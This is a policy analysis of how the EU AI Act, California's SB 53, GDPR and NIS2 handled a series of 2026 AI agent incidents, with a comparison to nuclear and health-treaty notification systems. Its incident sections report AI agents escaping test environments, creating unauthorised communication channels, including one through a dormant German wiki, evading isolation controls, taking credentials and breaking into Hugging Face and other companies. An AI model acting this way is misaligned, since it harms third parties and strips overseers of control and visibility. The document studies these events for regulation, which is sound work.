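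*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That supports a modest first law, but it does not settle which events firms should have to report, because a duty to report more events is still a transparency rule.

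The first objection to SB 53's reporting duty is its timing. A report that arrives after people have died can help investigators, but it is too late to warn the victims. The provision on model theft is particularly weak as a basis for a treaty, because SB 53 requires no report until somebody is injured. Other states would want to know about a stolen frontier model on the first day, while they could still look for the thief.

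The trigger also misses many of the events that have alarmed governments. California's November announcement cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, yet California officials concluded that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. It concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Because the trigger seldom applies, it cannot supply much of this evidence.

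The federal practices published in October show what a wider trigger could look like. As Hoefer describes them, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls or security measures. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, but not if an attacker's instructions mainly caused the agent's behaviour. The practices define near misses separately and set up channels for sharing both kinds of event with NIST and two federal security agencies. Sharing is voluntary, but the definition avoids two of SB 53's problems because it requires neither an injury nor a judgement about catastrophic risk.

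Some critics want to extend reporting to more models as well as more events. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a model below the 10^26 threshold has no duty to report such a worm, whatever damage it does. But extending the duty to small open models would be difficult in practice, because their developers often cannot see how other people use them.

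On balance, the case for a wider trigger is stronger, at least for frontier developers. The fear of too many reports comes from laws that cover hundreds of thousands of organisations, while only a handful of firms train models above California's threshold. Even if each of them filed a short notice every week, a small team could read them all. Loss of candour is the more serious concern, but legislators can address it by limiting how courts and regulators use the reports, without leaving stolen models and escaped agents out of the trigger.

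## How the laws handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of four cases in which AI agents run by OpenAI or Anthropic had acted on outside systems in ways nobody had asked for. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that breach to the EU's AI Office, while California said its law did not require a report. Much less is known about who reported the other three cases and when.

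### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's fullest account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to message each other and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of the training environments. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and continued testing, but the agents reached the internet again in July.

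| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an internal outage |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face and compromise part of its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
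| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face's records, as summarised in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

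Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack several days before the developer did, but did not know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and promised to contact the services' owners directly.

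OpenAI's date of discovery matters because most reporting deadlines run from when a firm becomes aware of an incident. The people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI also did not run its main monitoring system on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A firm that monitors its tests poorly therefore becomes aware of an incident later and has a later deadline, unless the regulator treats it as aware of what it should have known. Ireland's regulator took that approach with Twitter under the GDPR.

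A duty to report near misses could have brought the case to the AI Office much sooner. About six weeks before the breach, OpenAI staff saw agents leave their test environment without harming anyone, which is a clear near miss.

### Whether OpenAI owed the AI Office a report

OpenAI told the European Commission about the breach quickly. On 31 July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). OpenAI went public on 21 July, so the Commission heard within about a day of OpenAI connecting its agents to the breach. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, would have given it five days, until 25 July. The date of the formal report is not public.

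A firm may report an incident out of caution, so OpenAI's filing does not prove that the law required it. The AI Act required a report only if the breach caused one of the four kinds of harm that make an incident serious and Article 55 covers the models involved.

Two of the harms are easy to rule out. Nobody is known to have died or suffered harm to their health. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and even if it is, the disruption was not irreversible, because the company rebuilt the affected machines.

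An infringement of fundamental rights is a little more plausible, because data protection is one of those rights. But the security company Elastic notes that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets. That is far less than the large-scale interference the Commission's draft guidance describes.

The best argument for reporting the incident under Article 3(49) is that it caused serious harm to property, if property includes computer systems. Hugging Face could not safely use some of its systems until it had rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists. However, the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its machines worked normally again after the repairs. The draft guidance does not settle whether this counts as serious harm to property.

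The Code fits this incident much better than the Act does, because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. That category surely includes a breach in which an intruder obtains credentials and moves through several internal systems. OpenAI had therefore promised to report an incident like this one, whether or not the Act required it.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. This follows the narrow reading of Articles 2 and 55, since the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters regards this as a defect in the law because firms necessarily run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

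DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, takes the opposite view. It argues that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, and that its provider has a duty to report serious incidents.

OpenAI's August account supports each side in part. The unreleased model drove the main attack, but agents running on Sol reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the harm was serious enough, then, a released model had done something reportable. Sol came out in July, so a lawyer might question whether it was on the market on the days in question.

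The testing exemption does not cover testing in the real world, as MLex (2026) points out, and another company's live servers are part of the real world. Opponents can reply that "testing in the real world" means a planned trial, and nobody at OpenAI planned this one.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law.

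Herbosch treats the breach as reportable, which is the better view on which models count, because Sol was involved. The case for a legal duty is weaker on the harm test, which has received less attention. Even if the Commission announced that Article 55 covers every internal model, a firm whose agent broke into another company could still argue that it had caused no serious harm to property.

### Why California did not require a report

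State officials said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident bear them out:

- Theft or tampering: OpenAI has not disclosed any theft or alteration of a model's weights, and nobody was hurt.
- Catastrophe: the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of dangerous conduct. But nobody died, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.
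- Loss of control: OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but this caused no death or injury.

Deception is the only category that is really open to argument, because it does not require an injury. The agents communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, and set up a new one after OpenAI removed the first. They also worked around the controls meant to isolate them. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill. As for a higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models are becoming capable enough that a real loss of control is possible.

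The counterargument is that evading a control differs from deceiving the person who set it up. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two OpenAI employees described the agents' behaviour in detail. According to Küsters's summary of their talk, some agents' written reasoning appears to have acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, and the main problem was spotting such passages among millions of records, not concealment. Agents that write down what they are doing in logs their developer keeps are not obviously deceiving the developer.

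The officials' reading is therefore defensible, though a stricter regulator could have reached the opposite conclusion on deception. OpenAI's report would then have been due by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the breach. If New York's law had been in force, the deadline would have been 23 July, but it would have been just as unclear whether the incident had to be reported.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill. Commenting on the case, Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

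### What Hugging Face had to report

The GDPR and NIS2 placed any duty to report on the victim. Hugging Face announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If it was reasonably certain by noon on Monday that the intruder had compromised personal data, its GDPR notification was due by noon on Thursday.

Whether Hugging Face had such a duty depends on what the agents saw. On 16 July, the company was still checking whether the breach had affected customer data. If test solutions turned out to be the only customer content involved, the risk to people was small. Credentials complicate the assessment, because a named person's credential can be personal data and can also give access to more. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Staff messages contain a lot of personal data, so Hugging Face would have had to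 establish whether the agents read any.

Hugging Face also stores datasets for its customers. It would usually be a processor of any personal data in them, so it would have to notify the customers but not the authorities. It promised to contact any affected parties directly.

The July announcement mentions a report to law enforcement but none to a data protection authority. After a breach in 2024, the company told both, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* and Dataconomy (2024). It may have decided that the 2026 breach put nobody at risk, or it may have notified an authority without announcing it. Forlini could not establish whether or when the company had told the FBI about the 2026 breach.

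NIS2 probably applied more clearly, if Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider under the directive. The company hosts models and datasets and runs applications for its customers, so it fits the definition at least as well as most AI developers do. Because it suspected a malicious act, the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines would have applied regardless of how many users the incident affected.

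The threshold depends on suspicion, and on 13 July Hugging Face reasonably suspected an attacker, so it does not matter that the agents turned out not to be trying to do damage. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Forlini recounts. It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face reported under NIS2. If it did, the report could have helped other services look for the same intruder, but it could not have led the authorities to OpenAI.

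OpenAI's agents also gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. If OpenAI counts as a cloud provider, this could be an incident under NIS2 too. The company says customer data, products and availability were unaffected, so a duty to report would depend on whether the access appeared malicious and could have severely disrupted operations. The drafters had human attackers in mind, and it is unclear what "malicious" means when a firm's own software gains the access.

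### RubyGems, the German website and Anthropic's tests

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software. Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, in part by looking for a way to exploit a recently discovered security flaw, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws. It has not said when it first learned of the activity. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

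The known facts do not establish that OpenAI broke the rules, although Euractiv's headline implies it did. If OpenAI's version is right, there was no harm to report. If the researchers are right, the agents looked for a flaw to exploit but are not known to have damaged anything, so the event was a near miss, which the Act does not require firms to report. Detection is the more troubling problem, because the regulator would have learned nothing about the event if outsiders had not gone looking.

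OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts, The Next Web reports. The case became public in the week of 31 August, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. By then, according to Reuters, the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed an official report of the incident. The Next Web quotes the Commission as saying in September that OpenAI had filed one. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, but based this on its own article from earlier that month, so the claim may have been out of date. The Next Web's version seems more likely, though the filing date is unknown.

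Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly, having reported only its worst incident. If OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, which did little harm, its approach looks less narrow and harder to predict.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. As with OpenAI, the Commission had heard about the incidents before the announcement. The officials described this as bilateral contact and expected both firms to send more information. They did not mention a formal serious incident report from Anthropic, and none appears to have become public since. The available accounts do not show when the break-ins happened or when Anthropic discovered them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic, which has also signed the Code, met the five-day limit.

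The legal analysis is much the same as for Hugging Face. Unauthorised access to three companies fits the Code's cybersecurity category, but it is doubtful that this meets the AI Act's harm test. SB 53 would require an injury or deception, and nobody has reported either.

### How regulators and firms responded

In August, the European Commission made its first regulatory move under the Act by asking more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and how they train their models, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests followed incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the start of September, the Commission also publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

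In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies but said that the first requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Uuk, the Commission was still questioning both firms in late November.

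A quick private briefing had given the Commission early notice but not the details it needed. Firms choose what to put in such briefings. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can do little more than impose fines, but the Act also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require firms to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins, and to better secure the whole development process, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One expert quoted there accepts that OpenAI may want to prevent a catastrophe but thinks the rules could also hold back competitors less able to afford them.

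Monitoring would address OpenAI's delay in discovering the breach, but it would not lower the threshold for reporting one. A firm that detected an identical break-in within minutes would still not have to report it to California unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer.

OpenAI also said in September that the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events. On 16 September it announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models taking actions that nobody intended, and disclosed several more cases. The framework is meant to speed up disclosure and may well do so, but OpenAI wrote the conditions that trigger a report and can change them, and no authority can penalise the company for missing its own deadlines.

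California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents by early October (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued the company, blaming the Hugging Face breach on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The state would struggle to argue that OpenAI unlawfully failed to report the breach, because it had already said that the breach fell below SB 53's threshold. A subpoena can obtain everything an incident report would have contained and more, but the state must first learn of the incident from someone else.

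The table shows which reports are publicly known. Reports may have been filed even in cases marked "None known", because California keeps developers' reports confidential and European authorities seldom announce the ones they receive.

| Incident | EU AI Act (developer) | SB 53 (developer) | GDPR and NIS2 (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Reported, but lawyers dispute whether the Act required it | None known; the state said the breach was below the threshold | None known; NIS2 duty likely if Hugging Face is a cloud provider |
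| RubyGems | Not reported | None known | None known |
| German website | Disputed: one outlet says reported, another says not | None known | None known |
| Anthropic's three companies | Commission briefed; no formal report known | None known | None known |

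## How nuclear and health treaties pass national reports to an international body

For decades, governments have had to warn each other about nuclear accidents, under a 1986 convention, and about outbreaks and other threats to public health, under the International Health Regulations (IHR). No law in force in 2026 required officials in Brussels or California to warn the rest of the world about OpenAI's agents.

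### What the nuclear convention requires

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country and acknowledged the accident only on Monday evening, after a worker's contaminated shoes had set off a radiation alarm that morning at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away. By then the radioactive cloud had drifted over several countries whose governments had not known to take precautions, such as keeping dairy cows indoors.

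Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in September 1986. It entered into force on 27 October, which required the consent of only three states.

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give notice of an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect safety in another state. The article covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, transport and the radioactive power sources in spacecraft.

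This trigger includes some near misses. If a reactor's cooling fails and a large release seems likely, the state must notify even if engineers later prevent the release. It does not have to notify if the damage will clearly stay inside the building. Article 3 lets states report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, which would include an accident with a nuclear weapon, since weapons are not on the list.

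The state must notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may physically affect "forthwith". The Convention does not turn this into hours, and it does not define when a state becomes aware of an accident. The first notice needs only the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The state must then promptly send whatever it knows about:

- the facility involved, and the "assumed or established cause"
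- how the accident may develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- radiation measurements
- protective measures outside the site

A state can report a suspected cause before anyone has proved it, and it must send updates at appropriate intervals. Other states may use the information freely unless the reporting state marks it confidential.

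Each state names a contact point that is available at all hours, and so does the IAEA. When the IAEA receives a notification, it must immediately inform its member states, the Convention's parties, other states at risk and relevant international organisations. NIS2 gives national authorities discretion that the IAEA lacks, since they inform ENISA "where appropriate".

### From the control room to other capitals

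The Convention does not require plant operators to report anything. States have to impose that duty in their own law, and copying the treaty into a statute does not create it. Ireland, which has no nuclear power stations, reproduced the Convention in a schedule to a 1991 Act (Irish Statute Book). A country with reactors needs much more detailed rules.

American rules have long given the operator of a power reactor 15 minutes to recognise and declare an emergency, starting when its instruments show one. The operator then has another 15 minutes to tell state and local authorities, and must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of the declaration. It therefore cannot postpone these deadlines by taking a long time to decide what has happened.

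If instruments show an emergency at noon at a reactor on the American shore of Lake Ontario, the operator has to declare it by 12:15, tell the local authorities by 12:30 and tell the Commission by 1:15. If radiation could reach Canada, the United States must then notify Canada and the IAEA forthwith, but it has no fixed deadline for doing so.

Domestic rules also require reports of far more kinds of events than international rules do. American operators must report some unplanned shutdowns within hours, although hardly any of these could release radiation across a border. Officials therefore receive many reports they never need to forward, and operators do not have to judge whether an event matters to a neighboring country such as Canada.

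The Convention works badly when a state stays silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, Mayak. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state notified the IAEA of an accident. Even if an accident did occur, Russia could have argued that the Convention did not apply, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health.

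The Convention does not let the IAEA demand an explanation in such a case. Article 6 requires a state to answer questions from affected countries, but only if it has already provided information about the accident. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, unless one of the states has opted out.

Chernobyl and the ruthenium cloud are only two cases, so they are weak evidence of how promptly states usually notify, but they do show that neighbours can detect a large release without being told.

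### From the clinic to the World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 197 parties. In 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, states rewrote them to cover much more than a list of diseases. They can apply to chemical and radiological events. If a notification to the World Health Organization (WHO) concerns the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), WHO must pass it to the IAEA immediately.

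Unlike the nuclear convention, the IHR describe how reports move within a country. Annex 1 requires states to be able to detect unusual illness locally and report it upwards immediately. Regional officials, where a country has them, must assess reports immediately and send urgent ones to the national level. National officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Under Article 6, the state has 24 hours from that assessment to notify WHO through its national focal point, the office that handles IHR messages at all hours.

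In England, a doctor who suspects a disease on a national list, which includes measles and food poisoning, must tell the local authorities within three days, or by phone as soon as possible if the case is urgent. The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025) explains the later steps. The UK Health Security Agency is the focal point for the UK and its overseas territories. It assesses the event with disease experts, and the health ministry must approve the notification before it goes to WHO.

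If a report of a suspected Lassa fever cluster reaches the focal point at noon on Monday, the assessment should be complete by noon on Wednesday and any notification should reach WHO by noon on Thursday. Kohl, Arthur and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, describe the IHR rule as a duty to report within 72 hours of detection. Notification can take longer than that, because the 72 hours don't include the time a report spends at the local level before it reaches the focal point. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* expected local and regional delays to matter more than national ones.

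The 48-hour requirement is also weaker than it looks, because it describes what a country must be capable of, and the 24-hour deadline in Article 6 starts only once the assessment is done. In proposals compiled by WHO (2023), Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all asked for a 48-hour limit in Article 6, running from when the focal point receives the information. States left it out of the text they adopted in 2024.

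Domestic reporting is much wider than international notification. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, counted 951 events over the decade, of which 340 came from within Australia. Tuberculosis, legionnaires' disease and measles made up most of the domestic reports. The focal point often used these reports to trace people who had shared a flight with a patient, which is useful even when WHO does not need to be notified.

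Australia's records do not show which events the focal point passed to WHO, or why. Its states and territories decide what to report to the focal point and when. California's officials can similarly decide whether to pass AI incident reports to the federal government.

### The four questions in Annex 2

Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and influenza of a new subtype always require notification. For everything else, officials answer four questions, which WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* reproduces with examples. If at least two answers are "yes", they must notify. Otherwise, they reassess when they learn more.

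On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo an international emergency. The outbreak had already spread to Uganda, according to APAnews' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis* (2026). Global Health Data Governance Watch's *Monthly global health data governance strategic brief*, an unsigned briefing, gives 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths as of 16 May. The strain was Bundibugyo, one of the rarer kinds of Ebola.

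| Question | Answer for the 2026 Ebola outbreak |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes. Ebola kills many of the people it infects, and the examples cover dangerous pathogens even when there are very few cases |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Arguable. Congo has had many Ebola outbreaks, but few of this strain |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes, at the latest when infected travellers reached Kampala, Uganda's capital |
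| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Yes. Many countries restricted travel during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 |

Congo could have answered "yes" to the questions on impact and restrictions as soon as a laboratory confirmed one case, so its duty to notify did not depend on anyone crossing a border. Uganda also had to assess the cases on its own territory, and under Article 9 states are separately expected to tell WHO about imported cases within 24 hours where practicable. WHO could therefore have learned of the outbreak from Uganda if Congo had not reported it.

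The questions test only whether an event *may* be an international emergency. WHO's director-general later decides whether it is one, after consulting the state and an expert committee. This division produces many false alarms. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* applied the questions to past outbreaks and found that they caught 95.6% of the events of international concern, but also flagged 62% of the others. According to the paper, this is a good trade-off as long as the number of notifications stays low, since missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than checking a harmless one.

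The United States notified WHO of 59 potential emergencies in about five years, according to *Notifications of Public Health Events under the International Health Regulations* (2014), and WHO declared only one of them, the 2009 influenza pandemic, an official emergency. Kohl and colleagues list contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill among the American events that WHO shared with other governments.

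Officials who use a checklist can still disagree. Talwar and Kirk cite a 2011 study that asked focal points to assess fictitious events. The focal points differed from each other, and from an expert panel, on which events to notify.

### What WHO can do when a state says nothing

Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use sources other than government notifications, such as news coverage. Article 10 then requires WHO to ask the state concerned to verify these reports. The state has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide whatever information it has.

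WHO's staff search through a large amount of material to find a small number of useful leads. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which acts as WHO's regional office for the Americas, screened about 1.64 million articles between July 2023 and March 2024 (PAHO, 2024). It found 1,590 potential signals or other pieces of relevant information, 22 of which required verification from governments.

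WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January, more than 24 hours later.

WHO normally cannot make a state's notification generally available to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few other conditions. This confidentiality may make governments more willing to report early, but it also delays the warning to other states. The IAEA, by contrast, forwards every notification at once.

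Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 strengthen WHO's position slightly. If a state refuses help with an event, WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks the changes against the old text, shows that states likewise "should" now keep WHO informed of events that do not clearly require notification and consult it about them. States must also appoint a national authority to coordinate how they carry out the IHR, and adjust their laws where necessary.

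The amendments still contain no penalties. A new committee of all the parties will promote compliance only in a "non-punitive" way. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the amendments before they took effect, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the amendments first. The parties therefore had different duties under what looks like one set of rules.

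### How well states comply

In the Americas, governments were the first source for 51 of the 73 potentially international events that PAHO (2021) assessed in the year to June 2021. PAHO found 12 of these events through the media and asked governments to verify them. It received verification for eight, after a median of 1.5 days and a maximum of 28 days. Governments had still not answered the other four requests months later.

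WHO sent 255 verification requests worldwide in 2025, and states answered 61% of them within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan (2026), who reports these figures in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*, objects that WHO did not explain what happened to the other hundred or so requests. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO for the same information. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many of those requests were answered late and how many were never answered.

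In a December 2024 test, PAHO reached every focal point in the Americas by email or phone, and 91% replied to the email within 24 hours, so contacting governments does not seem to be the main difficulty. A real event takes longer because officials have to decide what to say and get permission to say it. In the *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, 89% of focal points surveyed considered the 24-hour limit for notification reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices first, and those interviewed called delays inevitable.

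The whole delay from the first illness to the notification is harder to measure. WHO promotes a target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the health authorities and seven more to start responding. Talwar and Kirk could not test Australia against this target because the country's system did not consistently record when events began or were detected. An AI incident form that left out the dates of the incident and its discovery would create the same problem.

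Governments seldom admit to withholding a notification, so there is little evidence about their motives. The usual explanation, which the encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations* also gives, is that they fear losing trade and tourism. The article describes seven major reviews of the West African Ebola epidemic, all of which blamed poor compliance with the IHR for much of the slow response.

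Governments have some reason to fear that other countries will penalize them for reporting an outbreak. South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, shortly after its scientists identified it, and dozens of countries quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science.

Annex 2 makes this tension worse because a high risk of restrictions counts towards the duty to notify. A state is therefore most clearly obliged to report when reporting may harm it the most. A country that hosts a leading AI developer could face a similar choice if it expected other states to ban the developer's models after an incident.

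### What depends on physical spread

Both treaties rely on radiation and disease being hard to hide from neighbouring countries. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout, and an infected traveller can turn up at a hospital in another country. A stolen AI model, by contrast, can cross a border without leaving a trace in the country where it arrives. An AI agent's attack is easier to notice, but the victim may not know what is responsible, as was the case for Hugging Face.

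That also limits what an international body could learn by asking questions. WHO usually knows which government to ask, because news reports of an outbreak include its location. After an anonymous cyberattack, an AI body might have to ask every government with a large developer. It would also have fewer unofficial sources. Hundreds of clinics may see patients in an epidemic, but if an agent misbehaves in a test environment, the firm running the test may be the only one to see it. Outside researchers did find the RubyGems activity, but only months later.

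The two treaties assign responsibility differently. The IHR cover events in a state's territory, which works for a disease but not for an AI agent whose developer, servers and victims are in three different countries. The nuclear convention also covers the activities of companies under a state's jurisdiction or control, which makes it clearer which state is responsible when a developer runs its models abroad.

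Some of the nuclear convention's language would not work for AI. The weather forecasts it calls for would not help predict where a copied model will go, and a duty to warn "physically affected" states has the same weakness as the NIS2 test of which states are affected. Annex 2's questions about serious impact and unusual events need the least change. Its question about international spread needs more, because it relies on signs such as a patient's travel history, while software can reach every country within minutes.

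Health officials also have laboratory tests and shared case definitions. A test can confirm Ebola, so officials in Kinshasa and Kampala can agree on what counts as a case. No comparable test exists for whether a model deceived its developer or an agent was out of control, so two governments could examine the same logs and disagree about whether to notify.

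## Letting one report serve several authorities

One incident can fall under several of these laws. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital in Lyon and copies patient files, the hospital has to notify France's cybersecurity and data protection authorities, and the agent's developer may have to notify the AI Office. If the developer is American, it may also have to report to state authorities.

Governments and international bodies have tried four ways of reducing the extra work, and each solves a different problem.

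| Kind of alignment | What the laws have in common | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared portal | The place where firms file | Firms don't have to find and log in to several systems | Questions, deadlines and triggers can still differ |
| Shared form | The questions and the format of the answers | Firms write one account, and authorities can compare and forward it | The laws can still disagree on whether and when to file |
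| Substituted compliance | The legal effect of a report, since one filing satisfies both laws | Firms file once | The second authority may never see the report |
| Shared trigger | The events that firms must report | An event that one authority hears about is reportable to the others too | Firms may still have to file several times |

The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, so only a shared trigger for reporting, not a common portal or form, would have changed what the state received.

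### The EU's single entry point

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would create a single entry point, an online portal where firms could report an incident under several EU laws at once. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the principle as "report once, share many". ENISA would build and run the portal.

The portal would take incident reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA (digital resilience in finance), and the laws on the resilience of critical services and on electronic identification. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting platform ENISA would build on.

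The hospital in Lyon would log in, perhaps with a digital identity wallet, and enter the facts once. The portal would then pass the relevant information to each authority. The hospital could retrieve its report later and add to it, so staged reporting would still work. ENISA would run the system but could read the reports only where one of the laws allowed it. This design comes from the Commission's original wording, which the Council of the EU (2026) reproduced in a June draft that would delete most of it.

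In February, the Commission described the plan to member states in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It estimated that the portal would cost €6 million to develop and need eight staff to maintain. ENISA would have 18 months to develop the portal and would test it separately for each law. If the Commission found it insecure or unreliable, firms could wait up to 24 months before having to use it.

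The portal would not change what triggers a report under NIS2 or the GDPR. Under NIS2, the hospital would still have to decide whether the break-in could severely disrupt its services, and under the GDPR, how much risk it poses to patients.

Most deadlines would also stay the same. Suppose the hospital becomes aware of the theft at noon on Monday. Its early warning under NIS2 is due by noon on Tuesday. Its fuller NIS2 notification and its GDPR notification are currently both due by noon on Thursday. The Commission's proposed reforms would combine the two filings but also extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, or noon on Friday, so these two deadlines would no longer coincide.

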